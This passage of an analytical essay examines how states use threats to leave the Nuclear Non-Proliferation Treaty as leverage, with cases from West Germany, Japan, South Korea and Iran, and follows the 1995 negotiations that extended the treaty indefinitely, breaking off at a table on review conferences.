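A threat to leave the NPT gives a state leverage because other governments fear it might then build a bomb. The threat therefore depends on latent capability, but more capability does not always make it stronger. The political scientist Tristan Volpe explains why in a 2023 book, which New Books Network's *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"* summarizes. The stronger power has to believe that the state will arm if its demands are refused and hold back if they are met. A state with almost no nuclear industry, such as Luxembourg, cannot credibly threaten to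 arm. A state on the edge of a bomb can make that threat, but its promise to stop there is hard to trust. According to Volpe, the most useful level is around the point where a state is gaining the ability to make plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

There is also a limit to what a state can ask for, because a stronger power will weigh the concession against letting the state arm and against stopping it with sanctions or bombs. The stronger power won't bomb an ally, and sanctions would damage a relationship it values, so a concession is often its best option. Against an enemy, it may prefer force.

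### West Germany and Japan delay ratification

A government can sign a treaty and still put off ratifying it. West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969 and ratified it in May 1975. Japan signed in February 1970 and ratified in June 1976. Both had large nuclear industries, and the superpowers badly wanted them bound by the treaty.

West Germany made some of its gains before it signed the treaty. From 1966 it had a seat in NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group, which gave it a voice in planning for American nuclear weapons after Washington dropped the proposed joint force. The United States also told its allies that the treaty would not stop a future federal European state from inheriting British or French weapons. Bonn did not want the treaty to stand in the way of European union.

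The later bargaining was about inspections. West German and Japanese companies feared that inspectors would take commercial secrets. Engineers at Karlsruhe proposed that inspectors use instruments at a few "strategic points" to track the flow of nuclear material, instead of moving freely through plants. The phrase "strategic points" went into the treaty's preamble, and in 1971 an IAEA committee based a model safeguards agreement on the idea. West Germany had said on signing that it would not ratify until the IAEA reached an agreement with Euratom, the European Community's own nuclear inspectorate. Under the 1973 agreement, Euratom kept its inspectors and the IAEA largely checked their work. Japan then demanded and received terms as good as Euratom's.

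Part of this concession harmed all members. Under the 1971 model agreement, routine inspections covered the places a state had declared, and mostly just the strategic points within them. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme for years under these rules, some of it at a site inspectors visited regularly. The IAEA learned of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Japan also wanted protection. In January 1965, three months after China's first nuclear test, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told President Johnson that he personally thought Japan should have nuclear weapons if China did. Johnson promised that the United States would defend Japan. A 1969 Foreign Ministry policy paper recommended that Japan forgo nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make them. In August 1975, when Japan had still not ratified the treaty, President Gerald Ford assured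 Prime Minister Takeo Miki in a joint announcement that the American commitment covered nuclear as well as conventional attack. Some accounts also count the return of Okinawa, which Washington agreed to in November 1969, among Japan's gains from this leverage, but the Americans had another strong motive for returning it, because they feared that local protest would cost them their bases there.

Japan kept its leverage after it ratified the treaty. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter wanted to stop Japan from starting a plant at Tokai that separates plutonium from spent fuel. Japan objected that the treaty entitled it to one, and Carter let the plant run. Since 1988 Japan has had long-term American consent to reprocess fuel of American origin. It now owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. Japan says the plutonium is for reactor fuel, but because of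 it, any American president who considers weakening the alliance also has to wonder what Japan would do.

The allies mostly gained assurances, inspection rules and access to technology, which the United States could grant without giving up much. These gains neither advanced the disarmament promised in Article VI nor helped states that the United States was not already protecting. India asked in the 1960s for a guarantee against nuclear attack but got only a general Security Council resolution.

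### South Korea

South Korean President Park Chung Hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers in 1971, because he doubted that the rest would stay. He also ordered a plutonium separation plant from France. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, partly because Canada would not otherwise sell it a reactor, but kept the French contract. American officials then warned that the whole security relationship was at risk, along with loans for a nuclear power station, and Park cancelled the plant in January 1976. He got very little in return, because his programme was still small enough to stop and the United States could do South Korea serious harm.

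South Korea did better the next time. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that the country might build its own nuclear weapons, or ask for American ones, if the North Korean threat grew. Three months later, in the Washington Declaration, the United States set up a Nuclear Consultative Group to discuss nuclear planning with Seoul and promised a visit by a ballistic-missile submarine, the first in decades. South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. It had no enrichment or reprocessing plant, but it had a large reactor industry, and about 70% of the public supported the idea of a bomb. The American government was also anxious to show that its guarantees held.

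A joint fact sheet of 14 November 2025, issued under Presidents Lee Jae-myung and Donald Trump, set the current terms. The United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and agreed to work with it on finding fuel. It also said it supports "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to American law and the two countries' nuclear cooperation agreement. Washington had refused this for decades. An enrichment plant would be legal under the treaty, and would give South Korea the main thing it lacks for a bomb.

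The weapons debate may not explain all of this. Lee had disclaimed any wish for nuclear weapons, and in the same fact sheet South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States and spend more on defence. Trump may have been selling the submarines more than rewarding restraint. The debate has also had drawbacks. In early 2025 the US Department of Energy put South Korea on its list of "sensitive" countries, which brings closer checks on scientific cooperation. Many Koreans blamed the talk of a bomb, while their foreign ministry blamed a security problem at an American laboratory.

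### Iran before and after the attacks

Iran once won major concessions through latent capability, without giving notice of withdrawal under Article X. By 2013 it had about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Its breakout time, the time a state needs to get from its permitted activities to the forbidden capability, had fallen to two or three months. In the nuclear deal of 2015, the United States and five other powers accepted enrichment on Iranian soil, which Washington had long opposed, and lifted the main nuclear sanctions. In return, Iran gave up about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium, which lengthened its breakout time to about a year. It also let inspectors see more than the treaty required.

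Iran could not make its nuclear deal last. Trump took the United States out of it in 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran rebuilt its capability, probably in the hope of a second deal. By June 2025 it had 972 pounds (about 440 kg) of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. By the IAEA's measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

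The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, over undeclared nuclear material that inspectors had been asking about since 2019. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. These dates come from a report by the IAEA's director general, published in Tabnak's *Text of Rafael Grossi's report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council*. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi rules out confirming that Iran's nuclear programme is peaceful without inspectors*. Iran was a party to the treaty throughout this period.

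By Volpe's argument, Iran had gone past the level of capability that is useful for bargaining. It had so much material that no promise to stop would convince Israel, and some American officials no longer believed such promises either. This explanation fits, though the 2015 deal shows that a state already enriching can still trade restraint for concessions if it accepts enough inspection and the other side is willing. Some Iranians draw the opposite lesson, that the country had too little capability, since nobody has bombed nuclear-armed North Korea. Both readings are plausible, and one case can't settle which is right. Between the useful level and a bomb, a state is in danger because it is close enough to alarm its enemies but has no weapon to deter them.

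### Two bills and no notice

Lawmakers announced the first bill to leave the treaty on 28 March 2026, a month into the war. Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) reported that parliament had not met since the strikes began. The bill would take Iran out of the NPT, repeal the law implementing the 2015 deal, and back a new pact with friendly countries on peaceful nuclear technology. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes the spokesman of parliament's national security committee, Ebrahim Rezaei: "The NPT has brought us no benefit." He complained that it had not protected Iran from attack by nuclear powers or from repeated strikes on its facilities. He also said that Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons was unchanged, which helps Iran's legal case but makes the threat to leave much weaker.

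A bill to withdraw from the NPT went to the Presiding Board of Iran's parliament in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). The deputy speaker promised that members would consider it and study its international implications. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to discuss leaving the treaty.

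None of this is notice under Article X, which has to go to the other parties and the Security Council. On 23 November the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said nobody had told his ministry of a decision to withdraw, and Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* found no sign that Iran had sent a notification. The three-month notice period has therefore not started. One member of parliament, Abolfazl Zohrevand, claimed in TASS's *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities* that the attacks had already "pushed" Iran out and that it need not announce anything. The treaty has no provision for leaving that way, and Iran's government contradicts him.

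The decision to withdraw does not seem to lie with parliament. The chairman of the national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, said in Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* that members would pass the law by urgent procedure once the state had decided. This lets the leadership threaten to withdraw without committing to it, but foreign governments can see that too. In October a journalist asked Baghaei whether the ministry meant to use the bill as diplomatic leverage against the IAEA. According to Sputnik Iran's *Baghaei: For now we are members of the NPT* (2026), he answered that the debate was very serious and that Iran knew its obligations for as long as it was a member.

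Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, has made the most usable version of Iran's threat to leave the NPT. Sputnik's *Iran's Foreign Ministry: Iran is still a party to the NPT and has not decided to withdraw* (2026) reports his statement that Tehran might leave if military action against it resumes. Washington can at least infer from this what it would have to do, or refrain from doing, to keep Iran in.

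Iran has a poor record of carrying out such threats. In January 2020 its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that Iran would leave the treaty if European governments took its case back to the Security Council. They did so in 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September, but Iran remained in the treaty.

### What the threat has won

So far the threat has won Iran nothing visible. On 9 September 2026, a little over five months after the first bill, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association, the board had found Iran in breach again in June, this time for keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites. The United States has kept up a naval blockade. In November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the economic pain was so great that no further military action was needed, which suggests that Washington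 does not feel pressed to make an offer.

The threat may still have had an effect that outsiders can't see. Iran has put seven conditions to Washington, and Qatar's prime minister was reportedly carrying a revised version in November. If an agreement follows, it will be hard to say what part the treaty played, because Iran is also offering to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, through which a large share of the world's oil passes. Baghaei's briefing, reported in Mehr News' *Iran not to drop its conditions under pressure, threats*, gives the strait much more prominence than the treaty as a bargaining chip.

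Iran is also withholding inspections. It suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, agreed new procedures with Grossi that September, and cancelled them on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution. The agency has been unable to track the enriched uranium for about eighteen months and cannot say whether Iran has diverted any. Iranian officials will let inspectors into the damaged sites only after a permanent end to the war and on Iran's conditions. Grossi replies that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran still insists that it is a loyal member, and in a letter quoted in the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) it affirmed its "firm commitment" to full safeguards once conditions allow.

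This gives Iran much of what it would get by leaving, with fewer of the disadvantages. Giving notice of withdrawal would give the United States and Israel three months in which to strike and a stronger argument for doing so. Leaving would also end the safeguards agreement on which Russia's fuel deliveries to the Bushehr power station depend. It would weaken Iran's claim to enrich uranium, which rests on Article IV, and Baghaei gives the right to peaceful nuclear energy as one reason for Iran's membership. North Korea's half-membership after 1993 was similar, but the United States responded to it with talks, whereas Iran has been met with a blockade.

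### Consent or coercion

A sceptic would say that the allies' bargains mattered little, and that states stayed in the lower tier because stronger states forced them to. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) offers a theory of this kind. Each superpower wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, but would have lost by restraining its own allies while the other did not. They therefore colluded, each pressing its own allies, and together could impose penalties that few states could withstand. On this account, the promises of technology and disarmament explain little, and the treaty defined what the two powers would punish.

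The negotiating record supports much of this. The Americans and Soviets wrote Articles I and II between themselves, and the Soviet Union kept its Warsaw Pact allies in line without offering them anything comparable to what West Germany received. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) similarly argues that West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions because the United States threatened to withdraw the military protection it depended on. Park's retreat in 1976 is an even clearer example.

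Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the pressure is hard to see because it works before a weapons programme starts. Sanctions have seldom stopped a programme already under way, which makes them look useless. But since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws cutting off aid to states acquiring the means to make a bomb, governments that depend on the United States have had good reason not to start one. The states that start anyway, such as North Korea and Iran after 1979, are isolated and have little to lose, so sanctions fail against them. Miller tested this argument statistically on weapons programmes from 1950 to 2000.

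His argument is persuasive about which states start a programme but weaker about why the others don't. States that depend heavily on the United States usually have its protection as well, so it is hard to tell whether they are restrained by fear of sanctions or reassured by the guarantee. Most of the treaty's members also never had the engineers or the money to build a bomb, or any particular enemy to build it against, so their restraint can be explained without pressure or bargaining. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to adjust for the fact that states uninterested in the bomb are more likely to join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue one. That suggests membership itself has some effect, though a statistical correction of this kind can only account for motives that are measured.

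West Germany came under heavy pressure to sign because its signature was valuable, which also gave it the leverage to win concessions in return. The sceptics are right that the allies were not free to walk away. But a threat can work even if a state would be reluctant to carry it out, and the United States evidently thought a West German or Japanese bomb was likely enough to justify concessions to prevent it.

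If joint pressure holds the system up, the system should weaken when the great powers fall out, and Iran is a fair test. In 2006, after the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, Russia and China let the Council order it to stop enriching uranium and then voted for sanctions. In September 2026 both voted against the board's resolution and joined Iran in stating that it had no legal basis. Trump tried to revive the earlier cooperation on 19 November, when he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Republic World's *Trump Underlines 'No Nukes for Iran' at Meet with Xi-Putin* reports that he said the three largest nuclear powers had to cooperate against proliferation, and that this was "what we're doing in Iran". The three leaders' declaration did not mention the Iran war, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

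Some of the collusion remains. Kommersant's *Iran's parliament is ready to leave the NPT 'as soon as possible'* reports that the Kremlin does not want Iran to leave. Russia and China can defend Iran more easily as a member with a grievance than as a state that has left, and this probably restrains Tehran more than anything Washington has said about the treaty. After Shenzhen, a reporter asked Baghaei whether Iran would need Russian and Chinese consent to change its nuclear doctrine. According to Sputnik, he replied that Tehran consults both governments and that its friends know it makes its own decisions on national security.

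## The 1995 bargain over extending the treaty

Threatening to leave the treaty gives leverage only to a state that might build a bomb, and most members never could have. In 1995, however, every member had a vote on how long the treaty would last. Article X(2) called for a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect, where a majority of the parties would decide whether it should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". A majority required about 90 votes, and the nuclear-weapon states had five.

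The vote covered only how long the treaty would last. Some developing countries claimed that the treaty would expire in 1995. If so, they would have had much more leverage, because a deadlock would have ended it. Thomas Graham, an American lawyer who later led the US delegation, rejected this reading in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*. The wording supports him, because both options in Article X(2) keep the treaty in force for some time, but the article does not cover a conference that cannot decide.

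### Why the treaty had a term

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos gives a general explanation for clauses like this in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*. She modelled states that expect to gain from an agreement but don't know how the gains will be divided. A permanent agreement may leave one of them stuck with a bad share, whereas a limited term lets them see how the agreement works out and then renegotiate. Renegotiating takes time and effort, so a limited term makes sense when the uncertainty is large.

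Koremenos later tested the idea on 234 agreements drawn at random from the UN's treaty collection. About 60% of them involved a high degree of this uncertainty, and as Koremenos (2019) reports in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, the tests strongly supported her prediction that such agreements would have end dates. One of her examples is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which allocated export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers expected to grow. Because the agreement ran for a limited term, the countries didn't have to settle the dispute permanently, and later agreements changed the quotas. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983.

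She also cites the NPT negotiations as an example, and Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* describes them in detail. In 1967 West Germany, Italy and Switzerland did not know whether they would one day need their own nuclear weapons, or whether the treaty would hold back their industries. The Swiss found a permanent promise hardly conceivable in a field that was changing so fast. Italy's delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, warned against putting future generations in "an iron corset" that might burst. The figure of 25 years may have been chosen simply because nuclear technology was then about that old.

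West Germany and Italy acted much as the theory predicts. After 25 years they knew that American protection had held and the treaty had not ruined their industries, and by 1995 both supported extending it indefinitely.

The unhappy states in 1995 were mostly in the Non-Aligned Movement. They complained that the nuclear-weapon states had failed to keep the promise in Article VI, not that the treaty's effects were uncertain. An unhappy coffee producer could ask for a bigger quota in the next agreement, but an unhappy member of the NPT could only ask for a shorter extension. That could have hurt the unhappy states too, because the treaty also stopped their neighbours from arming.

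### Counting the votes

Opponents of making the treaty permanent had several alternatives. Jean du Preez, a South African delegate, describes two of them in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026). Under a "red light" plan, the treaty would run for 25 years and continue only if a majority then voted for another term. Under a "green light" plan, it would continue automatically unless a majority voted to stop it. Others wanted to attach conditions, such as progress on disarmament.

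In September 1994, barely half of the parties came to a preparatory meeting, which worried Western diplomats. Article X(2) required a majority of all the parties, so an absence would have the same effect as a no vote. The European Union pressed governments to attend, and the United States lobbied more than seventy countries. Western governments and Russia also decided to collect enough sponsors for a resolution on indefinite extension to make the result clear before the vote.

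In 2018 historians brought together in Rotterdam eight of the diplomats and advisers who had worked on the 1995 extension, and Onderco and Nuti (2020) published the discussion as *Extending the NPT*. Sven Jurschewsky, who ran Canada's strategy, recalled building a large database of national positions. He said some governments could not be in the same room as others, so his team sorted them into groups that got along and "told different stories to different people".

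The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995. Less than two weeks earlier, German diplomats had estimated that 101 states firmly supported indefinite extension and another 12 were leaning that way (Onderco and Van Wyk, *Birth of a norm champion*, 2019). The *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (United Nations, 1995) lists three drafts submitted by the deadline for proposals on the evening of 5 May. Canada submitted one for indefinite extension on behalf of 103 states, and eight more sponsored it later. Indonesia and ten other states proposed rolling 25-year terms and gained three more sponsors. Mexico submitted the third draft alone.

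Du Preez argues that the result was never certain. He says many of the delegations that signed Canada's proposal, especially those from the Non-Aligned Movement, did so without instructions from home and would probably have voted the other way. Two advocacy groups reviewed the delegations' speeches and found that only 63 to 73 states favoured unconditional, indefinite extension, while about 92 were undecided or preferred something else.

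Both counts could be right, because the advocacy groups were counting what governments said they preferred and the Germans were estimating how they would vote. A government might prefer a rolling term and still not want to vote against Washington. Canada's draft could have lost 21 of its 111 sponsors and still passed, so it would probably have passed in an open ballot. The result was less certain in a secret ballot, and the delegations had not agreed on which kind to hold. Malaysia said afterwards that it had wanted a secret ballot and that the outcome would have been different.

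The opponents could still block a unanimous decision. At first the Americans claimed not to care. Graham recalled in Rotterdam that he had told the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, that the United States would never vote for anything but indefinite extension and would be "happy to win by one vote". Dhanapala preferred a rolling 25-year term but cared more about avoiding a split. South Africa also argued that a bare majority would weaken the treaty, a reasonable fear because every state on the losing side could leave on three months' notice.

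The opponents therefore won concessions mostly in exchange for not objecting. The concessions may also have secured some votes. American officials had concluded by November 1994 that they would need to make concessions, and the participants in Rotterdam thought that without any, some sponsors would not have stood by the proposal they had signed.

### South Africa's proposal

South Africa had built six nuclear weapons under apartheid, dismantled them, and joined the NPT in 1991. It joined the Non-Aligned Movement in 1994, after Nelson Mandela's government took office. Its professional diplomats, led on this subject by Peter Goosen, favoured what they called the third option, under which the treaty would continue in successive periods, perhaps of 15 years, with a vote before each one.

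On 1 April 1995, in Pretoria, South African officials explained the choices to Deputy President Thabo Mbeki. Foreign Minister Alfred Nzo preferred a limited extension, and his adviser Abdul Minty wanted to support the Non-Aligned position. Mbeki overruled them. He thought the treaty too important to put at risk, and compared freedom from nuclear annihilation to a basic human right. He proposed supporting indefinite extension together with principles that would have moral weight but would not endanger the treaty. Goosen and du Preez drafted the principles overnight.

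Nzo announced the policy in New York on 19 April. He said the principles would not amend the treaty, but every review conference could use them as a "yardstick" for what states had achieved. He also proposed a stronger review process.

Jurschewsky gives a different account of where the principles came from. He says that he and Goosen began working on them at a pool table in an English manor house, during a seminar for diplomats, and finished a joint draft the day before the conference. Minty replied that no South African diplomat had authority for such talks, and that the idea came out of an internal debate he had led. Both accounts could be partly true, since Goosen could have taken ideas from the seminars to Pretoria. But Jurschewsky's job was to help the Americans get an indefinite extension, so if he is right, someone working for the side that wanted the extension helped set the conditions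 for it.

South Africa's decision also split the opposition. When the Non-Aligned ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, during the second week of the conference, South Africa and Benin prevented a common position against indefinite extension. France had persuaded Benin. The Non-Aligned states, more than half of the treaty's members, were left free to decide for themselves and were much easier to lobby.

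### How Dhanapala avoided a vote

Dhanapala started from the South African papers and negotiated in a private group of about 25 delegations. The principles went through 11 versions. Most delegations had no say in the wording, and the president's group drew senior diplomats away from the committee that should have been reviewing the record on disarmament.

The decision on extension needed the most careful drafting. Its operative sentence says that "as a majority exists" for indefinite extension, the treaty shall continue indefinitely. Opponents could let this pass without endorsing permanence, because they only had to accept that the other side had more votes. Dhanapala also avoided the word "consensus" and spoke of adoption "without a vote". The nuclear-weapon states wanted nothing that looked like a condition, so the negotiators put the three decisions on separate lines to avoid suggesting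 that the extension depended on the other two.

Once the Americans had agreed to extend the treaty without a vote, any government could spoil the plan by asking for one, and Egypt saw this. Egypt had accepted that it could not stop the extension. Its main concern was Israel, which was outside the treaty and had an undeclared nuclear arsenal. It insisted that the conference either vote on both the extension and a resolution on the Middle East or adopt both without voting. American officials wanted Israel's name removed from the resolution and went past the Egyptian delegation to appeal to President Hosni Mubarak, but the delegation held firm. The final resolution nevertheless did not name Israel, and Egypt refused to sponsor it. The United States sponsored it instead, along with Britain and Russia, which had agreed to do so before seeing the text.

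On 11 May the conference adopted the three decisions and then the resolution, all without a vote. Several delegations immediately recorded their objections. Syria said it could not agree to the extension while Israel stayed outside the treaty. Nigeria said it could not support an indefinite extension but would not block the majority. Egypt also said it could not support the extension, and Malaysia said the decision lacked the conference's consensus.

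### What the package promised

The package consisted of a decision on stronger reviews, a decision on principles and objectives, the extension itself, and the Middle East resolution. Only the extension clearly changed anyone's legal obligations, because Article X(2) had given the parties the power to make it. The participants in Rotterdam agreed that none of the promises were legally binding. A lawyer could argue that the promises still affect how the treaty should be read, since the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties tells interpreters to consider later agreements between the parties. But the text published by the NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) is mostly in the language of "should", which leaves a lawyer little to work with. The main promises fared as follows:

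| Promise | How firm the wording was | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A preparatory meeting in each of the three years before a review conference | A decision, starting in 1997 | Kept |
| A comprehensive ban on nuclear tests | "No later than 1996" | Treaty completed in 1996 but never in force |
| A ban on making fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in a bomb) for weapons | "Immediate commencement" of negotiations | No treaty and no sustained negotiation |
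| Reductions in nuclear weapons | "Systematic and progressive efforts", no date | Deep cuts for about two decades, then a reversal |
| Guarantees against nuclear attack | Further steps "should be considered" and "could" be legally binding | No general treaty |
| New nuclear-weapon-free zones by 2000 | "Would be welcome" | Treaties for Southeast Asia (1995) and Africa (1996) |
| New nuclear supplies only to states with safeguards on everything | "Should" be a precondition | Suppliers later made an exception for India |
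| A Middle East without weapons of mass destruction | A call for "practical steps" | No zone |

The test ban was the only disarmament promise with a date, and it was fairly easy to make because governments had been negotiating the ban in Geneva since January 1994. President Bill Clinton had mentioned it to Mandela in February 1995 when he asked for South Africa's support. The negotiators finished the text in 1996. India blocked its adoption in Geneva, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which approved it that September. The ban can take effect only after 44 named states ratify it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

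The nuclear-weapon states had also promised "utmost restraint" in testing until the test ban took force. China tested a weapon four days after the conference adopted the package, and France began a series of tests in September. The five kept the promise better after that. As of March 2026, none had declared a nuclear test since 1996, though du Preez listed a return to testing among the dangers facing the treaty. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the final test-ban talks in Geneva, later spent years urging governments to sign or ratify the ban. He recalled that the norm against testing came under heavy pressure, especially from the Americans.

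The effect of the promised reductions is harder to judge. Malaysia complained in 1995 that stockpiles were "far greater" than when the treaty began, but by its own figures the United States and Russia had 40,000 warheads between them, about 3% more than the 38,700 in 1970. The total had also been falling from a much higher peak in the 1980s. At the start of 2025 the world had about 12,200 warheads. Most of the cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the retirement of surplus Cold War weapons, and would probably have happened without the 1995 decisions. The last of those agreements, New START, expired in February 2026. Du Preez notes that no bilateral arms control agreement now remains, and France has announced a larger arsenal.

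States without nuclear weapons made the most progress on goals they could achieve themselves. African and Southeast Asian countries negotiated their own nuclear-weapon-free zones within a year of the conference. But the Middle East resolution, which most Arab states regarded as a large part of what they got in return for extending the treaty, depended on Israel, which was not a party to the treaty and had not agreed to any of the conference's decisions.

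The treaty members without nuclear weapons could perhaps have got a better deal on guarantees against nuclear attack. It emerged in Rotterdam that the United States had been prepared to consider a legally binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against them if it needed to make that concession, but it never needed to. China would not change its own position on such guarantees, so the five nuclear-weapon states might not have agreed on a text, but the members without nuclear weapons did not find out how far the United States would go.

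The decision on principles also included a paragraph stating that attacks on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" raise serious concerns under the law on the use of force and could warrant action under the UN Charter. Iran was a party to the treaty when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026. Both governments denied that Iran's programme was peaceful, so even a much stronger paragraph might not have helped Iran.

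### Pressure and persuasion

Iran's delegate told the conference on 11 May that the nuclear-weapon states and their allies had sought support "by any means possible". There is good evidence of pressure. The participants in Rotterdam concluded that the White House had contacted the leaders of Mexico and Venezuela about their chief delegates. Venezuela replaced Adolfo Taylhardat, who had proposed a 25-year extension. Mexico's Miguel Marín Bosch kept his post but stopped pushing his own draft, which surprised people who knew him. According to Jurschewsky, Canada had shared some of its ideas on principles with the Mexicans, who turned them into conditions for extending the treaty.

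*A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) argues that the United States used arm-twisting and divided its opponents to outmanoeuvre a large majority of states and make an unjust arrangement permanent. On this account, it could do so because the Cold War had ended. A reluctant state could once hint that it might move closer to the Soviet Union, and Washington had to take that into account, but by 1995 there was no other superpower to turn to.

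Their point about the end of the Cold War is persuasive, and it explains why West Germany got more in 1967 than the whole Non-Aligned Movement did in 1995. But they go too far in saying that the nuclear powers rejected a demand to recommit to disarmament. The five powers reaffirmed Article VI in the decision on principles but refused a timetable, which would have been worth much more.

American pressure also explains South Africa's choice less well than it explains Mexico's silence. Onderco and Van Wyk point out that seventy other countries received similar approaches, and that the ruling African National Congress had old friends in the Non-Aligned Movement to consider. Clinton and General Colin Powell both wrote to Mandela, but du Preez, the official who handled the letters, says they had no direct influence on the decision. He is defending his own delegation, but the archives seem to support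 his account. If Canada already had 101 votes, South Africa's practical choice was to help shape the result or be on the losing side.

### Permanence or a rolling term

In his closing statement Dhanapala told the delegates that a permanent treaty did not mean "a permanence of unbalanced obligations". Malaysia and Nigeria disagreed. Malaysia said indefinite extension gave the nuclear-weapon states a "carte blanche" and might be taken to legalize their weapons "for eternity". Nigeria argued that it removed the urge to negotiate quickly on disarmament. Iran tried to preserve the idea of a bargain by calling the result a "conditional indefinite extension", since the other decisions were part of the same package. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, also stress that the package was a single deal. But the extension stands even if the other decisions are not carried out, because the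 nuclear-weapon states had made sure that it carried no conditions.

Supporters of permanent extension answered that the treaty protected the states without weapons at least as much as the states with them. Nzo said that South Africa had given up its bombs because it saw its security in the treaty, and that ending the treaty, whether through conditions or a fixed period, was unacceptable. A government that thinks its neighbour's promise not to build weapons may lapse in 25 years has a reason to keep open the option of building its own, and the reason grows stronger as the date approaches. The Americans similarly worried about what Russia and Germany might do when a fixed period ran out, and about Iraq and Iran. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, described the result as "permanence with accountability", with meetings in four years out of five.

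Singh, the adviser to India's prime minister, later blamed the extension for India's decision to test in 1998. The participants in Rotterdam thought the extension probably had little to do with it and that domestic nationalist politics better explained the Indian and Pakistani tests. They had all worked on the 1995 conference and may be biased, but India's weapons programme was much older than the extension.

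Under a rolling term, the first renewal would have come up at the review conference due in 2020, which the pandemic delayed until 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Du Preez suspects that the parties could not have agreed on another period, given how badly that conference went. He accepts that permanence eroded the leverage in Article X, but thinks that the treaty's future depends on whether states stay committed to it, whatever its formal length.

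The 2022 conference is a weaker example than he suggests, because it failed when Russia alone blocked a final document that needed consensus. A decision to extend would presumably have needed only a majority of the treaty's members, as it did in 1995, and it is hard to believe that most of them would have chosen to let it end. The greater danger under a red-light plan would have been low attendance. If half of the parties had stayed away, as they did from the September 1994 meeting, there might not have been enough votes to renew the treaty even if everyone present wanted to.

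A green-light plan would have avoided this, since the treaty would have continued unless a majority voted to end it. Indonesia's draft was probably such a plan, because Malaysia, one of its backers, said that it would "in effect" have provided indefinite extension. A green-light plan would have reduced security very little. It would also have weakened the lower tier's threat, because the nuclear-weapon states would have known that a majority was most unlikely to end a treaty it relied on. Still, the opponents in 1995 could not credibly threaten to end the treaty either, and they got a test ban text and the Middle East resolution mainly because other governments wanted to avoid an embarrassing vote. Under Indonesia's plan, they could have had another such vote every 25 years.

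## Review conferences: what objecting has won

In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, which was the only decision about its duration that it left to them. Since then, members without nuclear weapons have pressed the five nuclear-weapon states mainly at review conferences, which meet about every five years. They did best in 2000 and 2010, when the five accepted long lists of commitments but then kept few of the important ones on disarmament. Six of the eleven conferences have ended without an agreed text, including the last three.

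### How a conference reaches a decision

Article VIII(3) guaranteed only the first review conference, in 1975. Members asked for more, and the 1995 package set them at every five years. A conference lasts about four weeks and follows three annual preparatory meetings. One main committee deals with disarmament, another with safeguards and non-proliferation, and a third with civil nuclear energy. Each committee tries to agree on a section of text. The president combines the sections into a draft and revises it until nobody objects or time runs out.

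The rules of procedure do allow voting. If delegates can't reach consensus on a matter of substance, the president must wait 48 hours, after which a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide, provided it includes more than half of the states attending. The states without nuclear weapons have always had enough votes to do this but never have. A final document is a political commitment with little legal force, so a text that passed over American or Russian objections would be a list of requests those governments had just refused. Delegates therefore look for wording that all five nuclear-weapon states will accept, which lets each of the five strike out criticism of itself. Every other member has the same power, and Mexico and Iran have both used it.

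| Year | Agreed review? | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | The president, Inga Thorsson of Sweden, wrote a compromise herself, and developing countries attached their objections |
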